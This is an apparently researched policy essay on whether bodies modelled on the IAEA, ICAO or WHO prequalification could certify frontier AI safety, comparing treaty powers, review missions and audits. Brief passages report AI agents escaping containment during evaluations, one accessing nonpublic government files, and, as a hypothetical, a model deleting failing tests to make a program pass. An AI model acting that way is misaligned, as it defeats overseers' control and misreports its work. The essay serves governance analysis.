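# International organizations as certifiers of frontier AI safety

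## What certification means and what an AI certifier would certify

Certification is a formal finding, by a body other than the maker, that a product, an organization or a state meets a stated standard. Several governments, AI executives and researchers want an international body to certify the most capable AI systems, and they usually point to an existing agency as the model. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched such a proposal in September 2026, he compared the future body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority like the IAEA that could inspect systems and require audits. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay that recounts the OpenAI proposal, favours the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as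 the model.

The international agencies in these comparisons do not license the things they deal with. National authorities license reactors, airliners and medicines, including medicines that the World Health Organization (WHO) has examined and listed. An international body that certified an AI system as aligned (roughly, doing what its developer and users intend) before the developer trained a more powerful one would therefore do more than these agencies do in their own fields. How much more depends on what certifying means.

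### The agencies that serve as models

The IAEA, founded in 1957, writes safety standards for nuclear installations and radioactive material and sends teams of experts to states that ask for a review. It calls regulating safety "a national responsibility", and its standards do not bind states, as Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, notes in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*.

ICAO grew out of the 1944 Chicago Convention and helps its 193 member states agree on technical standards for civil aviation, which they then write into national law. It cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route, according to UNRIC's *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*. ICAO describes putting its standards into practice as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of states.

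WHO prequalification began in 1987 as a check on the vaccines UNICEF was buying. It now also covers medicines, diagnostics, bed nets and other goods, and WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,700 products. For a medicine, WHO evaluates the manufacturer's data and inspects the relevant sites, but WHO's *General Information* on its list of medicines states that approval remains the "sole prerogative of national authorities".

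People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often have in mind the agency's safeguards work rather than its safety work. Safeguards are the checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For these, the IAEA does have inspectors, over 275 by its own figures, and agreements under which states accept their visits. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme who wants a UN unit to evaluate AI models, cites the IAEA as his precedent, and the work he describes is safeguards. But an inspector who confirms that all the declared uranium is in place has learned nothing about whether the reactor's cooling pumps would survive an earthquake. Similarly, checking whether a company is training a model in secret would not show whether the model is aligned.

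### Certification and its neighbours

Setting a standard means agreeing on what counts as good enough before anyone checks. For example, a committee fixed the dimensions of A4 paper, and printers and folders all over the world are made to fit it.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to find how far it meets requirements set in advance. An accountant auditing a charity's books, for example, may find nine things right and one wrong. Auditing AI models is harder because the requirements are not settled. Regroup Playbook notes that a growing industry wants to audit models against a globally recognized benchmark, but that nobody has yet produced one.

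Certification adds a verdict and a signature. For example, an outside firm may certify a food factory after examining its system for managing food safety, one of the common uses listed in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). ISO/IEC requires the signature to come from a third party, which neither supplies what is certified nor has a user's interest in it. When a maker vouches for its own product, the term is "declaration". Regulators and government purchasing bodies are among the examples of *second* parties, because they represent users. On that reading, a state institute that tests a model for its own ministries is not a third party, and an international body controlled by such states might not be one either. A certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it.

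A licence is legal permission to do something that is forbidden without it. Even a skilled driver commits an offence by driving without a licence. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires each member state to run a licensing system for nuclear installations and to prohibit their operation without a licence. A government can make a certificate a condition of a licence, but the prohibition then comes from the government rather than the certifier.

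In a peer review, experts from other states examine one state's practice and make recommendations. Wilton Park's *Ensuring the legislative and regulatory framework to facilitate expanded access* notes that IAEA review missions take place at the request of the state concerned.

Prequalification is a purchaser's list of vetted suppliers or products. A town council, for example, might vet local builders and invite only those on its list to bid for school repairs, but other builders can still work for anyone else. WHO keeps such lists for UN agencies and other buyers of health products. The national regulator must still authorize each product, according to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification*.

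### The four powers

Any certification scheme, whatever it is called, needs someone to write the standard, gain access to what is being certified, decide whether it meets the standard, and enforce the decision. In a driving test, officials write the rules, an examiner gets into the car and passes or fails the candidate, and the police stop people who drive without a licence. If the examiner had to judge from a video that the candidate had filmed and edited, the licence would be much weaker evidence that the candidate could drive, even with good rules and diligent police.

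One body need not hold all four powers. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour for AI in which the UN offers a platform for coordination, standards bodies write technical requirements, independent evaluators verify compliance, and national governments enforce. It is still unsettled who can compel whom. WHO lacks legal force, so it relies on purchasers for enforcement, since a manufacturer that wants UN orders has good reason to seek a place on the list. This works because makers of products such as HIV medicines depend heavily on a few large buyers. Frontier AI developers sell to millions of firms and individuals, and it is hard to see which buyer would have similar influence over them.

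### Frontier AI, scaling and alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model can write text and software or use other programs to carry out long tasks. Engineers choose the data and the training method but do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and a certifier cannot tell how the model will behave by inspecting its weights.

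Scaling means training a more capable model, usually with more computation, or extending an existing model's training.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. It differs from capability. A model told to make a program pass its tests might repair the program or delete the failing tests. Both take some skill, but the user wanted only the repair. Alignment is hard to certify mostly because a test shows only how a model behaves when someone is watching.

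### Three things a certificate could cover

The most familiar candidate for certification is a finished model before its release, which a certifier would examine much as WHO examines a medicine. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a request by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory pre-release testing by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.

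AI systems can be dangerous before release, though. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached outside systems during evaluation, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update observes that these incidents came during testing, before any customer had the systems, so a certificate required only for release would have come too late. A certificate can also become outdated, since a developer may continue to train a model after the certifier has passed it. ISO/IEC provide for this with repeated checks, called surveillance, and with withdrawal of the certificate. But withdrawal achieves little once the weights have left the developer's control, because nobody can recall them.

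A certificate could instead cover a training run before it starts. The formal vocabulary allows this, since ISO/IEC include projects, designs and claims among the things that can be assessed. Nuclear regulators routinely do something similar. The treaty text reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019) defines a licence to cover siting, design and construction as well as operation, so a regulator assesses a reactor before it is built.

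ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that claims about existing events or results are true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. A certifier could only validate the alignment of a model that nobody has trained yet. The developer would submit a plan describing how much computation it would use, its data and training methods, how the previous model behaved, and when the company would stop. The certifier would have to infer from this plan how the finished model would behave. A structural engineer makes a comparable inference from the drawings of a bridge, using a well-tested theory of how steel carries loads. AI researchers have no comparably reliable theory for predicting a model's aims from its training plan. The previous model is also an uncertain guide, because developers scale precisely to get abilities that it lacked.

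The phrase "certify that it is aligned before scaling" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the certifier examines the existing model and the developer may go ahead only if that model passes. The result would then bear only indirectly on the successor, and the certificate would become a condition of a licence, which needs a state to enforce it. The phrase can also make the stronger demand that the certifier vouch for the successor itself, which does not exist yet. A compromise would split the training run into stages with a test at each, so that there is always a model to examine. The certifier would then need access to the company's work throughout the run.

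Certifying containment might be easier than certifying alignment. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities, and wanted developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection without judging the model's aims. A containment certificate would therefore be useful, but it would not certify that the model is aligned.

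The remaining option is to certify a state's system of regulation. Trager, Kreps and Harack call this jurisdictional certification in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, and they name ICAO as one of the bodies it is patterned on. Their proposed body would certify that a country's rules for civilian AI meet international standards and that the country enforces them. Countries that fail would lose valuable trade. The certifier would not need to examine any AI model, which avoids much of the dispute over commercial and military secrets. But an inspector could find sound laws and a well-staffed regulator and still know nothing about a model that a company in that country had just finished training. Certification also would not give the regulator a reliable test of alignment if it lacked one.

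### Why an international body, and why not

Trager and colleagues begin their argument with harm that crosses borders. In September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an agent of OpenAI, an American company, had accessed nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal, although a later review found no access to sensitive personal data, as Biometric Update reports. Such incidents give states a good reason to take an interest in one another's AI companies, but that interest need not lead to a certifier. The IAEA also observes that radiation risks cross borders, and it concludes that states should cooperate and exchange experience while each continues to regulate its own plants.

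Distrust between rivals is perhaps a better reason for an international certifier. Washington is unlikely to accept a Chinese regulator's word that a Chinese model is safe, and Beijing is unlikely to accept an American regulator's word about an American one. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, Accascina argues that this mistrust is grounds for internationally verified standards. He recalls that any arrangement looked politically impossible in 1953, when nuclear capability was concentrated in two hostile powers, yet the IAEA was operating four years later. He concedes that neither the United States nor China now shows much willingness to open its laboratories. The same mistrust makes it hard for an outside certifier to get the access it would need to reach a verdict.

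Some states cannot test models at all. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should go without the same assurance, though that count is rough because Japan, Singapore and others have founded their own institutes. UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* suggest a wide gap, with about 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. With this kind of shortage in mind, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in November 2026 for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

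Health ministries have faced the same shortage of testers for decades. WHO estimates that 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. It justifies its own product assessments partly by saying that governments often cannot verify products themselves, and countries without the laboratories or staff use its findings. The shortage of testers is therefore the argument for an international certifier with the most practical experience behind it. However, AI testers have no settled methods for assessing alignment of the kind WHO uses to judge whether a tablet works.

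The main argument against an international certifier is that national regulators already hold the legal power. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Neither the IAEA's safety staff nor ICAO nor WHO could have forced that shutdown. On this view, a second verdict from abroad would cause delay and add nothing the host government cannot order itself. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, made a related argument in October, telling Reuters that the bloc's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.

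The June episode can also support the other side. According to Accascina, the White House decided on the suspension and then on a partial release to roughly a hundred American institutions. People elsewhere who depended on the models had no independent finding to consult about whether either step made sense. An international certificate might have given them some evidence, though not a say in the decision. Whether that evidence would change what happens to a model depends largely on whether the governments that host the developers, chiefly those of the United States and China, would act on a finding they had not made themselves.

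## What the treaties and mandates allow

Two of the three agencies, the IAEA and ICAO, work under treaties in which governments promised in advance to act on an outside body's finding. The IAEA may approve a reactor's design and send inspectors into the building. ICAO's governing Council may rule that every member state must ban an airline from its airspace. Both powers depend on conditions that rarely arise in ordinary regulation. WHO prequalification has no treaty of its own.

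### When IAEA standards bind a state

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's founding treaty, the 1956 Statute, authorizes the agency to establish safety standards. These standards apply to the agency's own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment, services or information that the agency has supplied or arranged. They apply elsewhere only at the request of a state or of the parties to an agreement between states.

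Suppose a government asks the agency to help it obtain a research reactor and fuel. The Board of Governors, on which member states sit, must consider whether the proposed safety standards are adequate before it approves the project. Article XII then lets the agency examine and approve the reactor's design, partly to ensure that it meets health and safety standards. The agency can also require safety measures and operating records. Its inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to the people who work with the material. If they report a breach, the Board must call on the state to fix it and tell all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can stop the assistance and call for the return of the fuel and equipment.

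For a project of this kind, the IAEA holds all four powers, including something close to product certification. But it gains none of them when a government builds a power station with its own money or buys one directly from a foreign manufacturer. The penalty also matters only to the extent that the agency's help is valuable. The drafters expected the agency to become an important supplier, so they provided for depots of nuclear material and specified that its "staff" includes guards. In practice, states mostly traded with one another. An AI body that offered something comparable, such as computing power for countries that lack it, could attach conditions in the same way, but it would have no such leverage over a company with its own data centres.

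The rights in Article XII also apply where states ask for safeguards, but only "to the extent relevant" to the arrangement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards inspections, but safety reviews remain voluntary. Even specialists confuse safety reviews with safeguards inspections. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) credit the IAEA with "rigorous inspections" in nuclear safety, but cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty for those inspections.

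A state can also bind itself by writing an IAEA standard into its own law, which its regulator and courts then enforce. Or states can agree to turn the agency's principles into treaty obligations, as they did in 1994.

### A nuclear treaty without penalties

A diplomatic conference adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* in June 1994. According to IAEA (2024), the convention's obligations rest largely on principles that the agency had published the year before. It turned this non-binding advice into a legal duty, but only in very general terms. The preamble expressly commits the parties to "fundamental safety principles" rather than to detailed standards.

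The regulator that licenses plants must be able to inspect them and to suspend or revoke their licences. The state must keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. A plant's safety must be assessed before construction, before startup, and throughout its life. The first authorization to operate must rest on evidence that the plant as built matches its design. For plants already existing when the treaty took effect, the state had to make reasonably practicable improvements urgently. If it could not bring a plant up to standard, it had to plan a shutdown, though the timing could take account of energy needs and of social and economic effects.

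All of these duties fall on national governments. The IAEA serves as the secretariat, organizing meetings and passing on documents. The other parties read each state's report and ask questions about it at review meetings no more than three years apart. Their debates are confidential. The public summary needs consensus, so a state can block criticism of itself. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting, but the treaty provides for no court, fines or suspension of membership.

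Neighbouring states have a slightly stronger position. A government that plans a new plant must consult nearby parties that the plant is likely to affect. On request, it must give them enough information to assess the danger to their territory for themselves, but they cannot veto the plant. A similar right to information could be useful for AI, but "nearby" would need a different meaning, since an AI agent can reach a computer on another continent as easily as a nearby one.

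A treaty on this pattern could require every state that hosts AI developers to license large training runs and test models in stages, a considerable change from voluntary testing. But the developer's own government would still judge each model, so the international body would have nothing to certify.

### Who certifies an aircraft

The Chicago Convention gives ICAO more influence over standards than the IAEA has. Under the convention's text (PacLII, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944), the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. With today's membership, 24 of the Council's 36 states can adopt a standard, and 97 of ICAO's 193 members would have to object to stop it.

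Article 38 still lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary, provided it notifies ICAO. When ICAO amends a standard, the state has sixty days to give notice. A country that cannot afford the runway lighting in a new standard may keep its old lights if it tells ICAO, which then informs the other states. States cannot depart from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where no state is sovereign and Article 12 puts those rules directly in force.

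Silence counts as a state's acceptance of an ICAO standard, but not of an IAEA safety standard. An AI body with ICAO's rule would not stop states from declining requirements, but it would at least produce a public list of which states had declined which ones.

ICAO sets minimum standards, but states certify individual aircraft. Article 31 requires every aircraft on international flights to have a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registers it. Under Article 33, other states must recognize that certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's standards. When an airliner registered in Kenya lands in Paris, French officials may inspect its certificate, but they may not insist on certifying the aircraft again merely because it is Kenyan. If the aircraft fell short of an international standard when Kenya certified it, the certificate must list the shortfalls,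 and the aircraft needs permission from each country it enters. Scheduled international services need permission from each state they enter in any case, so every government controls foreign airlines' access to its territory, which those airlines badly want.

A certificate of airworthiness covers a single aircraft. Before aircraft of a given model can be certified, the aviation authority in the state of design has to approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The state of design is the country with jurisdiction over the company responsible for the design. After the manufacturer applies, the authority decides which requirements the design must meet, and the manufacturer shows by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that it meets them. The country of registration can then certify each aircraft after checking that it matches the approved type and is in a safe condition. The 1944 treaty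 barely covers this procedure. Article 41 mentions prototypes that manufacturers submit to "the appropriate national authorities for certification", and ICAO sets out the detailed rules in an annex on airworthiness.

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies Boeing's designs. Regulators elsewhere usually accept or validate its certificate without repeating all the work, though they became less willing to do so after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If AI followed the same pattern, the developer's home government would act as the state of design and certify its models. American and Chinese officials would then certify most frontier models, which would not reduce the mistrust between the two countries.

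Europe has moved the power to certify aircraft above the national level. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issues the type certificates for Airbus aircraft, and they are valid throughout the Union. EASA shows that one body can formally certify a dangerous product for many countries. But it acts under laws that its member states make together and that a common court can enforce. ICAO's members share no legislature that could make such laws, and neither do the United States and China.

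### The MH17 case

ICAO's strongest powers concern disputes between states. If two members cannot settle a disagreement about the Convention by negotiation, either can take it to the Council under Article 84. The parties to the dispute may not vote. The losing side can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice, and the decision on appeal is final. If an airline defies a final decision, Article 87 obliges all members to bar that airline from their airspace. If a state is in default, Article 88 requires the Assembly, in which all members sit, to suspend that state's vote.

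The Council first decided such a dispute on its merits on 12 May 2025, according to ICAO. The case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people, as AP (2025) reports. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case against Russia in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 bis, which requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists that article among the later amendments to the 1944 text that are in force. The Council voted that the two countries' claims were well founded in fact and in law. The countries then asked it to order Russia to negotiate reparation, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025).

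The ICAO Council issued its decision on 30 June 2025, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia contests the Council's jurisdiction, its reading of the law, its findings of fact and its procedure. It also maintains that the appeal has kept the decision from taking effect, Australian Aviation reports in *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*. The Convention appears to support Russia on this last point. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends most Council rulings. The exception is a ruling on whether an international airline is complying with the Convention, which normally stands during an appeal. Foysal's *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* counts five proceedings before the court over ICAO Council decisions, of which three have been decided, one was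 discontinued and one is pending.

The vote came more than three years after the complaint, and the losing state could then suspend the result by appealing. Even if Russia loses in court, the Convention's penalty for a state in default is the loss of its vote at ICAO. The ban in Article 87 applies to airlines that defy a ruling, and this case concerned a missile. The vote may still have been worthwhile. The Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, called it an important step towards establishing the truth for the victims' families. But an AI developer can train and release several models in three years, so a certifier with this procedure would usually be ruling on models no longer in use.

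Russia also complains that the Council relied on an investigation led by the Netherlands, which was a party to the case, and on facts that came mostly from Ukraine. Whatever its merits, this complaint is easy to raise under the Convention. Article 26 assigns the inquiry into an accident to the state where the aircraft came down. Article 55 lets the Council investigate obstacles to air navigation at a member's request, but no article gives it the right to enter a country and collect evidence. A ruling against an American or Chinese AI model would meet the same objection if the evidence came from a rival government, so a certifier would need its own investigators.

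### Prequalification rests on a general mandate

WHO's constitution, a treaty that governments signed in 1946, lists developing international standards for pharmaceutical products among WHO's functions but does not mention prequalification. WHO built its prequalification scheme under this general mandate, without needing any parliament to ratify it. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, has supported the scheme through resolutions.

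Article 21 of the constitution gives the Assembly a stronger power, to adopt regulations on the safety, purity and potency of medicines in international trade. Under Article 22, these regulations would bind every member that did not opt out in time, much as ICAO's standards do. The Assembly has used Article 21 for rules on disease outbreaks and on the classification of diseases and causes of death, but not to set standards for medicines.

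WHO can inspect a factory because the manufacturer has applied for prequalification and agreed to an inspection. It can refuse to list the product, or remove it later if the manufacturer stops meeting the standard. But a listed malaria tablet normally still needs registration in Tanzania before anyone may sell it there, and the Tanzanian regulator may disagree with WHO.

This would be the quickest existing arrangement to copy for AI, because a UN agency or a group of governments could start assessing models from willing developers without waiting for a treaty. But a developer with something to hide could choose not to apply.

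### The Baruch Plan

Governments once considered an international body with licensing power. In March 1946, a committee advising the US State Department, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its consultants, concluded that inspection alone could not stop states from making atomic bombs. Peaceful atomic energy needed much the same mines and plants as weapons, and it would be hard to recruit inspectors who knew as much as the engineers they were watching. The committee wanted an international authority to own and run the dangerous activities itself. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation, without anyone having to prove its owner's intent.

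Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and controlled, inspected and licensed all the others. It would have been an offence to run a dangerous project without the authority's licence, possess a bomb, separate bomb material illegally, seize the authority's plants or wilfully interfere with its work. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, and insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, would have stopped making them and disposed of its stock once the system was working.

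Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which only the Americans had, and then work out controls. Moscow refused to give up its veto. It also objected to an authority that would own and inspect industry on Soviet soil, where it expected the United States and its friends to have most of the votes. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. In December the Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put the plan into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether a more flexible American position on the veto might have saved the negotiations, or whether Stalin would have rejected any plan that denied him a bomb.

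The IAEA's Statute retains a small part of Baruch's idea. The agency can require states to deposit surplus plutonium and similar by-products with it, but only if it assists the project or the state has asked for safeguards. Baruch's proposed authority would have controlled such material everywhere.

A licensing authority for AI would face the same dispute over which steps come first. The leading state would have to open its laboratories before it could be sure its rivals had done so, and the states behind it would have to accept limits while the leader kept its advantage. The committee's worry about dual use also applies to AI, since the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

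### The three bodies and the four powers

The table shows what the legal texts allow each body to do. For the IAEA, it covers safety but not safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Body | Writing the standard | Gaining access | Deciding whether the standard is met | Enforcing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes, but the standard binds only the agency, projects it assists and states that agree to it | By right in assisted projects; by invitation elsewhere | In assisted projects; elsewhere it can only advise | It can withdraw its help and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights |
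| ICAO | Yes, and states that depart from the standard must give notice | The Convention gives no right of entry | In disputes between states, but not for individual aircraft | Members must bar an airline that defies a final ruling; a state in default loses its vote |
| WHO prequalification | Yes, for its own list | With the manufacturer's agreement | Yes, product by product | It can refuse or remove a listing; national regulators decide what may be sold |

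WHO has the weakest legal position of the three, yet it is the only one that routinely judges individual companies' products. Manufacturers apply because buyers use WHO's list, which can't be inferred from its constitution alone. Similarly, Article 33 of the Chicago Convention frees states from recognizing certificates based on inadequate requirements, but how much a country fears such a refusal depends on which states might refuse and how much traffic it would lose.

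Legal texts can also make a system look stronger than it is. Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety long before the 2011 Fukushima accident, thereby promising to keep its regulator effectively separate from the promoters of nuclear power. But at the time of the accident, the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

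## How states are reviewed in nuclear safety and aviation

The IAEA and ICAO send foreign experts to review national regulators, partly to catch weaknesses like Japan's before an accident exposes them. The experts examine laws, staffing and inspection records rather than the design of reactors or aircraft. The IAEA's experts give advice, which the host country may ignore. ICAO's audits produce a public score, and other governments sometimes restrict a country's airlines because of the findings.

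### A mission to a nuclear regulator

The IAEA's main review of regulators is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), launched in 2006. A mission begins with an invitation and uses the agency's safety standards as its benchmark (IAEA 2018). The government and the agency agree on the scope, which may include hospitals, waste stores and transport as well as power stations. The regulator then compares its own laws and practice with the standards, question by question, and drafts a plan to fix the shortcomings it finds. The visiting team reads this self-assessment before it arrives, so the host has considerable influence over where the discussion starts.

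Most of the reviewers are officials on loan from other countries. The team for a recent 12-day mission to China had 20 senior regulators from 17 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and the United States, plus four IAEA staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Borrowing officials gives the agency reviewers who do the same job at home, and it saves money. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €42.8 million of the regular budget to nuclear safety and security in 2026, compared with €171.4 million for verification (safeguards).

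On site, the reviewers interview officials, read licensing files and accompany some inspections. A Swedish reviewer might follow a Chinese inspector through a reactor building to judge how he inspects, not whether the reactor is safe. The team then writes a report with recommendations, suggestions and good practices that other countries could copy, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). A recommendation generally means that the host falls short of an IAEA requirement, while a suggestion means that it could do something better.

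The IAEA team in China concluded that the regulator's staffing must keep up with the country's fast-growing nuclear industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*. That conclusion may well help the regulator when it asks its government for more staff, but the team had no power to delay any reactor until the staff arrived.

Some missions come close to giving a verdict. In January 2026 a team found that Ireland complied with IAEA safety standards and described its regulators as independent, competent and trusted, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Finds Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026). Ireland has no nuclear power stations, so the finding mostly concerned areas such as the use of radiation in medicine and industry. The finding did not grant a licence, and Ireland would have lost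 no rights from a less favourable one.

A few years later, the host may invite a smaller team to check its progress. Belgium did so in March 2026, when reviewers spent five days on the recommendations and suggestions from a 2023 mission (Energy Jobline, *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium’s Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*, 2026). Britain asked for a seven-day follow-up, which found that the country had made progress in reinforcing its regulation, according to Power Technology. Good results from follow-up missions probably make the system look somewhat more effective than it is, because a government that has done little can delay the invitation.

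Recommendations can go unmet for years, as one did in India. In March 2015, an IRRS team advised the government to write the independence of its nuclear regulator into law. The regulator then existed only by government order. Parliament gave it a statutory basis in December 2025, in a broader law that opened nuclear power to private companies. The wish to attract investors may have done more to bring about the change than the IRRS mission did.

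The IAEA carried out its hundredth IRRS mission in Hungary in 2018, having averaged about eight a year. If that pace has roughly held, the total is now around 150. Ireland, Japan, Belgium and Lithuania all hosted missions in the first five months of 2026. Missions are voluntary, and a state that has never invited one does not have to explain why.

Hosts also have a large say in publication, and many publish quickly. The IAEA sent Japan its report on 6 May 2026, three months after the mission ended, and the Japanese regulator announced it online within a week, according to NRA Japan's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Lithuania's regulator published its report in July, about two months after the mission there, which found the country's regulatory system robust and mature, according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026).

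### A mission to a power station

The IAEA also reviews individual plants. Since 1982 it has offered Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions, again at the government's request. About a dozen experts, many of whom run plants in other countries, spend two to three weeks at one plant. Each covers a field such as maintenance, radiation protection or emergency planning. They watch shift handovers, sit in on training, read maintenance records and walk through the plant looking for leaks or missing labels. They discuss their findings with the plant's staff every day, then write recommendations and suggestions. About 18 months later a team usually returns and rates progress on each issue as resolved, satisfactory or insufficient.

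Of the IAEA's safety work, an OSART mission normally comes closest to examining a product, but the team mainly reviews how people operate the plant. It does not recalculate whether the building would withstand an earthquake. The IAEA cautions that a mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor a substitute for a full assessment of the plant's safety.

The operator knows the review dates long in advance and can tidy up, but this matters less than one might expect. An engineer with twenty years' experience can often recognize a badly maintained pump under fresh paint, and the operator cannot easily create years of maintenance records in a few weeks.

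### The three-yearly review meetings

Every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety must submit a report to the others every three years (ONR, 2026), so review does not require an invitation. For the tenth review meeting, held in Vienna in April 2026, governments had until 1 September 2025 to submit their reports, until mid-December to send one another written questions, and until mid-March to answer them. They answered all but 79 of the 5,481 questions, according to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026).

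In the first week, the delegates split into seven groups, each with a mix of countries that had large, small or no nuclear power programmes. Most delegations presented a report and took questions. Each group then agreed by consensus on a written review of each of its countries. The groups identified 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions in total. They also awarded 22 "good practices", but used different methods to judge them even though they had a common checklist.

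Thirteen of the 98 parties submitted no report, and another eleven, including China, submitted one late. Eleven parties did not attend the meeting. The Convention on Nuclear Safety report describes the number of parties that only partly met their obligations as relatively high, and adds that earlier meetings had the same problem. None of the parties that failed to report or attend has a nuclear power station, so the gaps are less alarming than they first appear. Iran's absence from the convention matters more, because Iran has a power reactor at Bushehr but, having never joined, has no duty to report.

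The questions can be detailed and useful, since the people who ask them run similar plants or license similar designs. But the meeting does not pass or fail anyone. A government can still present a courteous review as something close to a certificate. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, told the public in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations.

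The meeting also dealt with a dispute over Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022 and tried to report on as its own. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected the attempt and argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant's safety. The official summary reduced the dispute to a remark that one party had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, with a footnote recording that some parties disagreed. The delegates approved the summary by consensus at the end of the second week (ASNR, *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*), so the wording had to be acceptable to both Russia and Ukraine.

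Outsiders can read many of the national reports, but each government can keep its own private. By the time of the meeting, 12 parties had published theirs on the IAEA's website. The agency posts the rest 90 days after the meeting unless the country concerned objects.

### An ICAO audit step by step

ICAO's first assessments of states, in the mid-1990s, were voluntary and confidential. National aviation chiefs decided these were not enough, and in January 1999 ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), under which every member state is due for audit. ICAO has since gathered data through the programme in 187 of its 193 member states, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026).

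A state first signs an agreement with ICAO on the terms of the audit. It names a coordinator, describes its aviation industry in a questionnaire and assesses itself against ICAO's protocol questions, the standard list that auditors use everywhere. In June ICAO announces which states it will audit the following year. The auditors then visit the aviation authority and may also go to an airline or airport to see how the authority's supervision works in practice.

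The questions test eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system:

1. Aviation law that gives the authority its powers.
2. Detailed operating regulations.
3. An authority with clear functions and enough money to perform them.
4. Qualified technical staff.
5. Guidance and tools for those staff.
6. Licensing and certification, so that pilots and airlines prove they meet the rules before they start.
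7. Surveillance of those that already hold licences and certificates.
8. Resolution of the safety problems that surveillance uncovers.

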